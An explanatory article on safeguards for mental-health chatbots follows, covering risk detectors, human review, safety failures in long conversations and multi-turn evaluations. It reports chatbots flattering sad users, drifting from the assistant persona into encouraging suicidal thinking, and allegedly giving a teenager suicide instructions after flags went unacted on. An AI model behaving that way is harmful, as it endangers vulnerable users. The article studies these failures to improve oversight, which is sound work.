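# Model safeguards and human oversight for health chatbots

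## What the safeguards are and where people can oversee them

A health chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language when they write about symptoms, moods or worries. Most newer ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text until it can carry on a conversation. People tell these chatbots about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and delusions as well as sore throats, and some people talk to them for hours. Operators have responded with safeguards, which are measures to keep the conversation from doing harm and to get help to people in danger. Most safeguards run automatically, but a few depend on a person who reads what the user wrote and decides what to do.

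### Three kinds of service

APA (2025), a health advisory from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes general-purpose chatbots from wellness apps. Companies market general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for finding information and getting work done, but emotional support was among their most common uses in 2025. Wellness apps are built to help with stress or low mood. Because they make no medical claims, they are not regulated as medical devices.

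A third kind of service ties the chatbot to a clinician who is already treating the user or who oversees the tool. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2026, has examples of both. Lyra Health offers its chatbot only to patients who are in therapy on its platform. At Talkspace, therapists oversee a chatbot called Tee and can direct a person in crisis to an emergency room or send police to check on them. Purpose-built apps in the report include Ash, Abby and Headspace's Ebb.

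Whether a chatbot was built for mental health is a poor guide to its safety. The report cites a 2025 study in which therapy-focused chatbots did worse than general-purpose models on basic safety. When Stanford researchers sent a message with a subtle sign of suicidal thinking, one mental-health bot simply answered the factual question in it. A link to a clinician, however, means that somebody has a professional duty to act.

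Operators of any kind of service can also add deployment controls, which limit who may use the system, for what purpose and for how long, and set when it stops. Examples are Lyra's patients-only rule and Headspace's 30-minute limit on Ebb.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a woman has spent an hour telling a chatbot that she has lost her job and is sleeping badly. She then writes that her family would manage better without her, though she hasn't mentioned a plan for suicide. Counting each message from her or the chatbot as one turn, this might be the sixtieth.

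The first safeguard is the model's training, which shapes how it replies. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it has trained ChatGPT's models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. It also trains them to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. Training can also work against safety. APA warns of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good, which would be especially bad for this woman.

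The next safeguard is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. Anthropic's includes guidance on sensitive conversations, and an operator can rewrite such instructions without retraining the model. Training and the system prompt together make up the model-level safeguards, which work through the model's own behaviour.

A good reply to someone in a mental-health crisis would escalate, which means moving from ordinary conversation to a safety response such as asking about risk, giving crisis contacts or alerting a person. Escalating is a different skill from noticing distress. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer people to help.

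The operator may therefore run a risk detector (also called a classifier or guardrail), a separate program that reads the conversation and flags signs of danger. A sentence like hers is ambiguous alone and much less so after an hour of context, so it matters a great deal how much of the conversation the detector reads. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a design in which a small classifier sorts each user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others, with all earlier turns as context. A structured escalation begins once the system confirms the risk.

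According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Ash uses two models to detect messages about suicide or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), which means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. A fast model flags any message that might be about either, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. Neither model receives the chatbot's internal state or its replies, so detection is not affected if the chatbot has drifted into agreement with the user. However, this also means the detector cannot catch a bad reply to a message that looked harmless.

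A flag can change what the user sees. OpenAI's classifiers also check the chatbot's replies and block those that go against its safety training, although the company acknowledged that some got through, usually because the classifier underestimated their severity. OpenAI also reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models. Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's output more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. The banner can appear even when Ash replies as usual, for instance when a user mentions having been suicidal long ago.

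Up to this point no person has read the conversation, and whether anyone does depends on the operator's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers handled cases where users were planning to harm others, and that it referred these cases to the police if the threat was imminent. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Under Anthropic's written protocol for suicide and self-harm, automated detection leads directly to a banner. Concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as user reports, go through separate internal procedures.

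OpenAI later had people review some self-harm cases. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects a serious concern, the user sees a message that ChatGPT may notify this contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a short notice that leaves out the chat itself. These steps apply to our woman only if she has switched the feature on.

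The last layer is outside help from a person, such as a crisis-line counsellor, a relative, a clinician or an emergency crew. Anthropic's banner leads to helplines through ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The user has to act on the banner, whereas an alert, if it is sent, can bring in someone else without the user having to seek help. Testers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new teenage ChatGPT accounts linked to parent accounts. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, no parent got an alert, though older accounts with weeks of relevant history did eventually produce some. OpenAI told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY that the test does not reflect how the safeguards work in practice,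 according to *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. The company also suggested that the testing may have come before all the parental controls were active.

People can enter this sequence at more points than the reviewer's desk:

| Layer | Where a person can step in | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Clinicians write ideal answers and rate the model's replies | Before release |
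| Standing instructions | The operator and its clinical advisers draft and revise the text | Before release and at each revision |
| Risk detector | Staff set the threshold for a flag and read a sample of conversations without one | Before release, then continuously |
| Blocked or rerouted reply | A clinician approves or rewrites the reply | Before the user sees it |
| Human reviewer | A trained reader judges the flagged case | Minutes or hours after the message |
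| Outside help | A counsellor, relative or clinician talks to the user | Once the user or the operator makes contact |

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop supervises the system, examines flagged or sampled cases, and can intervene. Trusted Contact is a mixture, because a reviewer must approve every notice to a contact but nobody approves the chatbot's replies to the user. Either role can become a formality through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

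Another limit of human review is that reviewers see only the conversations the detector flags. If the detector misses the woman's message, even diligent, well-trained reviewers will not see it unless it turns up in a sample of unflagged conversations.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, involve a risk of suicide or self-harm. Suppose also that its detector produces the counts below. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't reflect the error rates of any real detector.

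| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No risk | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky conversations that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe conversations that it does not flag, here 94,050 of 99,000, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are truly risky, here 900 of 5,850, or about 15%. Even with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about five of every six flags are false alarms because safe conversations outnumber risky ones by 99 to 1.

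The imbalance is probably worse on a general-purpose chatbot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 1,500 and 700 people per million weekly users, with some overlap. The rates per message are lower, with 0.05% of messages containing explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

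The invented service's 1% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because users, messages and conversations are different units. The 1% is an assumption about a health service, where people come with their problems. An operator would have to measure its own rate, because it affects what share of the detector's alarms are false. If only 150 of the 100,000 conversations were risky, the same detector would find 135 of them and raise about 4,990 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would drop below 3%.

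OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change materially. For example, if a far better detector, with a specificity of 99.9%, screened the same conversations, 150 of which are risky, it would still flag about 100 safe ones. If its specificity slipped to 99.8%, a change few validation studies could detect, it would flag about 200 safe conversations, more than the number of risky ones. Anyone who estimated prevalence by counting flags would then report a sharp rise in suicidal users, even though only the detector had changed. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

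### How much should rest on the machine?

People who run or study these services disagree about how much of the work can be automated. Some think better models and automatic layers can do most of it, because people cannot read everything. At five minutes per conversation, reading the hypothetical service's 100,000 monthly conversations would take more than 8,300 hours, or about 52 full-time staff, and 99,000 of those conversations are fine. The readers would also be intruding on those 99,000 conversations. Automatic layers respond within seconds at any hour.

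The models have improved, too. In OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, its updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. It reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations.

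These are the company's own tests, and a 50% improvement means little without the starting rate. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so whether a response counts as "desired behaviour" depends partly on which clinician rates it. Many developers also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's conversations against a rubric. Results from single messages do not carry over to multi-turn tests, which use whole conversations.

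The opposing view is that no model should handle a crisis without an accountable human. APA calls these tools' crisis handling "limited and unpredictable" and accepts them only as a supplement to care from a qualified provider. It also objects that chatbots, unlike licensed clinicians, don't answer to a professional code or a state board and lack the legal duty to report potential harm that clinicians typically have. In 2026 epocrates, a medical reference service, quoted APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, as saying that AI tools work best when they complement a relationship with a licensed professional.

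Another problem is that users can tell a chatbot things they hide from people who could help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

Many users, however, have no clinician for a chatbot to complement. Just under half of US psychologists report having no openings, according to APA survey data in the Wall Street Journal report. Telling chatbots to refuse to discuss mental health would not solve this shortage. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, argue that refusal could abandon people in a crisis and lose the chance to direct them to help.

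The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. APA wants developers to build crisis detection, and it calls human audits of a representative sample the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks, which is far less than having people read everything. OpenAI has trained reviewers check every Trusted Contact notice before it is sent. The camps still disagree about whether showing a banner is enough after a flag, or whether a person must review the case and be accountable for the decision. Each company currently decides this for itself. Leibowicz and Saltz point out that the labs set their triggers for human review largely in isolation, with no independent check on the result.

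OpenAI has said that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. That would weaken the case for automation, which depends most on the assumption that a model that behaves well in the first turn will still behave well in the sixtieth.

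## Why safeguards weaken in long, emotional conversations

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and warned that its safety training may degrade in long ones. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and correctly gets a hotline number, but many messages later gets an answer that goes against the safeguards. The classifiers' tendency to underestimate severity needs a separate fix, because a company can retrain its model to behave better in long conversations and still have a classifier that makes this error.

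The post included no measurements and didn't explain the cause. "Degrade" is also imprecise, because the model itself doesn't change during a conversation, only the text it works from. For each reply, the model processes the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its context window, so it may process the sixtieth message along with an hour of earlier conversation.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a widely reported 2023 session between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the journalist Kevin Roose, in which the chatbot's worst responses came late in the conversation. Microsoft concluded that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length.

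Observations like these can't establish that conversation length causes the failures. People who write hundreds of messages to a chatbot are probably more distressed, on average, than people who write five. Long conversations would then contain more failures even if the model were as reliable at the end as at the start. Separating the effect of length from the effect of distress requires experiments, and only some of the proposed explanations have experimental support.

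### Short training, long conversations

One explanation is that developers train safe behaviour mainly on short exchanges. The model receives a message about self-harm, writes a reply and gets a reward if the reply is suitable. If nearly all the examples are a few turns long, the model learns what to do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts near the start of a conversation. This doesn't ensure that it will respond the same way when the disclosure follows two hours of talk about work and family, though it may, since models often apply what they have learned to situations unlike their training.

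This explanation is only a suspicion. OpenAI's remark about short exchanges fits it, but the company did not say how long its training conversations were. The weakening does not seem inevitable. Morrin reports that in a 40-turn test by OpenAI, an October 2025 version of GPT-5 held steadier than the August version as messages accumulated.

Safeguards may also weaken because the system prompt, which comes at the start of the text, becomes a smaller share of what the model processes as the conversation grows. A 500-word system prompt makes up about 91% of the text when the user opens with a 50-word message, but only about 2% after 20,000 words of conversation. The loss of influence could be slight, since influence needn't shrink in proportion to the share of text and developers train models to give these instructions special weight.

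The content of a conversation may weaken safeguards more than its length does. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, and its own earlier replies serve as examples of how the chatbot talks. If it has consoled and agreed with the user for fifty turns, it is likely to do so again, regardless of the instructions at the start of the conversation.

The evidence that standing instructions become less effective in long conversations is indirect. Morrin points to "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer, and to an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in one. Both make the effect plausible, but neither shows that it happens with instructions about suicide. An operator could test its own system by sending the same risky message at the first turn and at the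 sixtieth, then repeating the late version with the instructions restated just before it. If restating them restores the safe reply, the instructions had become less effective during the conversation.

### Sadness, agreement and warmth

The woman in the earlier example has written a lot, but she has also said she is unhappy, and there is firmer evidence that this changes a model's replies. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's side in a warmer style without changing the content. They used the result to further train five models, from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers.

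The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models on every set of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 7.4 points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the averages in the results. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without any personal remark.

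The experiment also measured sycophancy by adding a mistaken belief to the question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say it is probably London. The original models made more errors when the user did this, so sycophancy doesn't depend on warmth training. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' on these questions, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

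Further training can damage a model, so the team trained two of the models on colder rewrites of the same conversations. Their errors rose slightly at most and sometimes fell, which suggests that the warmth itself was the cause. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect. An operator who buys a model and adds "be warm and supportive" to its instructions may therefore make it more prone to errors.

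Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a safety test that only counted refusals would have missed the change.

These results show that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more agreeable, particularly towards sad users. The models were tested on single questions with a right answer, so the results don't show that the effect grows over a conversation or extends to suicidal thoughts. It seems reasonable to expect the effect with suicidal thoughts too, because "my family would manage better without me" is a bleak belief stated in distress, close to the combination on which the warm models did worst.

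Sycophancy could also compound over many turns. The user states a dark belief, the model partly agrees, the user takes this as confirmation and states the belief more strongly, and the next reply starts from the stronger version. This can happen even if no single reply looks bad. OpenAI's post describes a milder case in which a user feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the idea just by exploring it with curiosity.

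### Drift away from the assistant

A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to play one, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Anthropic, measured how far models move from that character. The team used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose inner workings are open to researchers. Each model answered the same questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, while the team recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The team then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state was.

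The team then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

In a separate experiment, the distance of a model's first reply from its usual assistant character correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Drift makes harm more likely but not certain, because some characters far from the assistant are harmless. In one case study, Llama drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thinking.

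The best evidence that drift contributes to harm comes from an experiment in which the researchers kept the activations from falling below the assistant's typical range. Harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on general tests of ability. The same adjustment reduced the harm in the Llama conversation. However, the users were simulated, the models are smaller and older than the leading commercial ones of 2026, and most of the harmful requests were unrelated to suicide.

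Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far. If so, a raw disclosure at the third turn could move the model about as far as one at the sixtieth, and long conversations would be dangerous largely because people disclose more in them, rather than because of their length alone.

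### Warnings that never add up

A detector that reads one message at a time evaluates the woman's remarks about her job, her sleep and her family separately. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, as at the invented service, and each remark is five times as common in risky conversations as in safe ones. One remark raises the chance of risk from 1% to about 5%. All three together raise it to about 56%, if the remarks are otherwise unrelated. But people who lose their jobs often sleep badly without being suicidal, so the actual increase would be smaller.

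A detector that reads only one message at a time necessarily lacks this information. How many people it misses as a result has to be measured, and OpenAI's admission doesn't provide an answer because OpenAI didn't say how much of the conversation its classifiers read. Giving a detector the whole conversation may bring back the earlier problem if the detector is itself a language model that handles long inputs poorly. Some danger also never shows up in the text. Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least.

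Warning signs can also disappear between sessions. When a user opens a new chat, the model cannot see earlier ones unless the operator's software carries something over. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately to someone who had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier chat. Its later safety summaries address this gap.

Starting a new conversation also has an advantage, because it clears away fifty turns of agreement. Memory that carries everything forward would bring back that agreement along with the warning. Morrin wants evaluators to check whether a model's recall of earlier conversations leads it to validate the user's beliefs and then worsen them. Ideally, an operator would carry over only the warning.

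### Three hundred chances to fail

Even if a model's safeguards never weakened, a long conversation would be more likely to include a serious failure than a short one, because it contains more replies. If each reply has a probability *p* of a serious failure, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% per reply and 300 replies, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

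| Chatbot replies | At least one failure, if 0.1% of replies fail | At least one failure, if 0.01% of replies fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

Both rates are assumptions. The woman's sixty turns contain 30 replies, and someone who talks to a chatbot daily could receive more than 300 within weeks. To keep the chance of a failure over 300 replies below 1%, the failure rate per reply could be no more than about 1 in 30,000. Ordinary testing can hardly confirm such a low rate, because a developer who checks 3,000 replies and finds no failures can only say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

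Failures probably cluster. A bad reply stays in the conversation and influences later ones. Emotional messages also tend to come in runs, and if the latest message largely determines how far the model drifts, failures should come in runs too.

Suppose that the invented service's 100,000 conversations all run to 300 replies and that 0.1% of replies still fail on average, but that every failure occurs in the most emotional tenth of conversations, where 1% of replies fail. About 95% of those conversations would contain a failure, typically around three. Across the whole service, only 9.5% of conversations would contain one, compared with 26% if failures were spread independently across all replies. But if all 1,000 risky conversations are in the emotional tenth, about 950 of them would contain a failure instead of about 260, so the people most at risk would fare much worse even though the service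 looks safer on average.

The chance of at least one failure is higher if the failure rate rises as the conversation gets longer. If the rate is 0.1% per reply for the first 100 replies and 0.5% for the next 200, that chance is about 67%. A developer who had tested only the first 100 replies would have predicted 26% for all 300.

So the 26% is neither a forecast nor an upper limit. If failures come in runs rather than at random, the first bad reply is a strong reason for the operator to step in, and a detector has several chances to notice the problem. Dividing 300 replies among ten separate chats would help if conversation length causes the failures, much less if emotional content does, and not at all if each reply fails independently.

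### Raine v. OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published its post, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company over his death by suicide that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. According to Morrin, the boy exchanged messages with ChatGPT for months, including more than 3,000 about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly eventually gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note.

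The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide but that the company did not block the conversations, according to Bloomberg Law. It contends that OpenAI had the technology to block them, because it already blocks users who seek copyrighted material, and chose not to use it for self-harm.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety measures by disguising his intentions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's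 suicide* recounts. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's flattery and safety.

No trial has yet tested either account. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of the boy's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge of the group (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four new suits in October, which the lawyers who brought them expect to join the group.

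The two accounts of the model's replies contradict each other less than they seem to. ChatGPT could have pointed the boy to help 100 times and still have given him dangerous answers at other moments. If the allegations are true, the pattern resembles OpenAI's own example, in which the model first suggests a hotline and much later gives an unsafe answer. If OpenAI is right that he disguised his intentions, the model failed in a different way, by accepting an innocent explanation that earlier messages gave reason to doubt. The public accounts don't establish which of these happened, and a single case cannot show how often such failures occur.

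If the complaint is right about the flags, detection worked but led to too little action. Better training might have improved the model's replies, but it would not have ensured that anyone acted on the flags, and a more sensitive detector would only have produced more of them. At the time, OpenAI described human review only for threats to others.

Repeated flags on the same user are also stronger evidence of risk than a single flag. With the invented service's detector, one flagged conversation has a 15% chance of being truly risky. If the detector also flags the user's next conversation, the chance rises to about 77%, assuming that the user's risk is unchanged and the detector's errors are independent. The errors won't be entirely independent, since a novelist writing about suicide could set off the detector every time. Even so, 200 flags on one account should prompt a closer look than 200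 flags spread over 200 accounts, and an operator that handles each flag separately cannot tell these situations apart.

It is uncertain whether blocking the conversations would have helped. Morrin cites research on crisis lines in which people often improved during supported contact, and unplanned disconnections could interrupt that improvement. Nobody has shown that the same holds for chatbots, but the research is a reason to doubt that simply ending a flagged conversation is the right response.

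## Testing whether a model stays safe over many turns

An operator can learn how its model behaves late in a long conversation only by testing it in long conversations, preferably before release. People can play the user, but having someone pretend to be suicidal for an hour raises ethical questions and is expensive, and operators have to repeat the tests for every new version of the model. Many researchers now have one language model play the user and another, the LLM judge, score the replies.

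### Inventing the patients

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed mainly at the mental-health company Spring Health. The test starts with 100 profiles of people for simulated users to play. Clinicians set the mix, with 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. Without the no-risk profiles, a chatbot could score well by treating everybody as suicidal. The team randomly assigned other traits, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models drafted the biographies and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the finished profiles.

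A profile can also include what the person wants from the chatbot. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The aim matters because the same reply can help one person and harm another. Most people can accept reassurance and move on, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether a surface is contaminated feels brief relief and then asks again. Each reassuring answer strengthens the compulsion, creating the kind of loop the title refers to.

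Real users often mention suicidal thoughts late and in passing, so a good profile for a simulated user delays revealing the danger. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 50 profiles a 20-step plan. One simulated user, a 24-year-old barista with urges to hurt herself, writes her first six messages about the café rush, unreliable tips and her roommate. GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles from a template, so clinicians were less involved in these profiles than in VERA-MH's.

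### Running and scoring the conversations

VERA-MH's simulated users improvise, so every run produces new conversations. Early versions were unconvincing because they thanked the chatbot profusely, wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and described their state of mind between asterisks. The team added instructions on style and told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

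A model can answer the same message differently each time, so one conversation per profile is too few. Belli and colleagues recommend two, and Weilnhammer and colleagues ran three.

The judge then scores the transcript against a rubric, a written standard for good and bad replies. VERA-MH's rubric covers whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. For each of these, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. Belli and colleagues found that both clinicians and LLM judges were more consistent when they answered such questions than when they gave an overall rating. The developer can also see which question the chatbot failed.

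VERA-MH gives one set of ratings per conversation, so the ratings don't show when a conversation went wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored every exchange, meaning a user's message and the chatbot's reply, on 13 kinds of risk. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford. With scores for every exchange, an operator can look for the reply where the problem began.

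### Checking the judge

An LLM judge also needs to be tested. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley et al., 2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o judge's agreement with their majority rating was 0.81.

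The judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less. Even within this group, in 63 of their 229 disagreements, one clinician rated as "best practice" what another rated as having a high potential for harm.

The LLM judges were weaker at identifying high potential for harm, the most important category. Of the 106 ratings that a majority of clinicians placed in this category, each of the four judges caught between 82 and 90, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%. Each judge was very consistent when it rated the same conversations again, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.98, but this does not rule out repeated mistakes.

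Errors of this size make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose one model fails in 2% of test conversations and another in 10%, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also wrongly fails 5% of good conversations. The measured failure rates would be 6.5% and 12.5%, so a fivefold difference would look less than twofold. Three-quarters of the better model's measured failures would be false alarms. Clinicians therefore need to read a sample of the conversations the judge passed as well as those it failed.

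In 144 of the 270 ratings, the clinicians found that a chatbot had failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. They found that it had missed the signs of risk altogether in only 4. A test that checked only for dangerous information would have missed most of these failures, since the clinicians recorded information about suicide methods in just 10 ratings.

### Repeating the test for every version

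A test result applies only to the model version tested, and companies update their models often. Rerunning the test is fairly cheap. Belli and colleagues put the cost of VERA-MH at about $220 per model in May 2026.

Small changes in the score are hard to interpret, though. If one version passes 190 of 200 conversations and the next passes 182, the drop from 95% to 91% could easily be chance. To tell whether a drop this small is real, an operator needs to run several hundred more conversations or closely examine the profiles on which the two versions differ.

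The test itself can also change, because the models that play the user and the judge are usually commercial products that their makers can alter without notice. An operator can detect changes in the judge by having it rescore the same set of old transcripts each time the test is run and checking whether the scores differ.

### What the outside tests found

Cheng and colleagues ran their 50 profiles against three models for up to 20 exchanges each. The simulated user followed the prepared plan regardless of the chatbot's replies in one condition, and in the other adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the chatbot had begun to give way. The judge ended the conversation at the first breach of a boundary, so the results cannot show whether a chatbot would have recovered.

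| Model | Conversations with a breach, fixed plan | Average exchange of first breach, fixed plan | Average exchange of first breach, adaptive user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

The adaptive user did not cause many more breaches (88% overall), but it caused them in about half the time.

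The breach rates look worse than they are because about half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling the user that they would definitely be fine. Such promises are bad practice with someone who has panic disorder and keeps seeking reassurance, but they are much less serious than encouraging suicide. Language that approved of self-harm was among the less common failures. In a case of intermediate severity, a newly sober father who distrusted doctors asked Gemini to be his private sponsor, and it agreed to strict nightly check-ins and promised confidentiality.

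The result is also weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length than the title suggests. The fixed plan grows more demanding as it goes on, so a first breach around the ninth exchange could come from the harder questions rather than the length of the conversation. The adaptive user produced a first breach in about five exchanges. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. GPT-5.2 also wrote the profiles, played the patient and acted as judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. The researchers checked a sample of the recorded breaches by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not missed breaches.

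Weilnhammer and colleagues' study is larger and used a wider range of models. The team ran each of 30 profiles three times on each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations with a median length of eight exchanges. They reported in a February preprint that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models.

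A model's risk varied with the user's condition and with what the user wanted, which an overall score did not show. GPT-4o, for instance, was riskier with psychosis and mania than with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at its worst when the user wanted closeness or to romanticise their distress. The researchers also found trade-offs, so a model that did less of one kind of harm could do more of another. An operator that trains its model to stop one failure should therefore rerun the whole test.

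The study has since passed peer review. *Nature Medicine* published it on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The study's senior author, Matthew Nour, works at both Oxford and Microsoft AI, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

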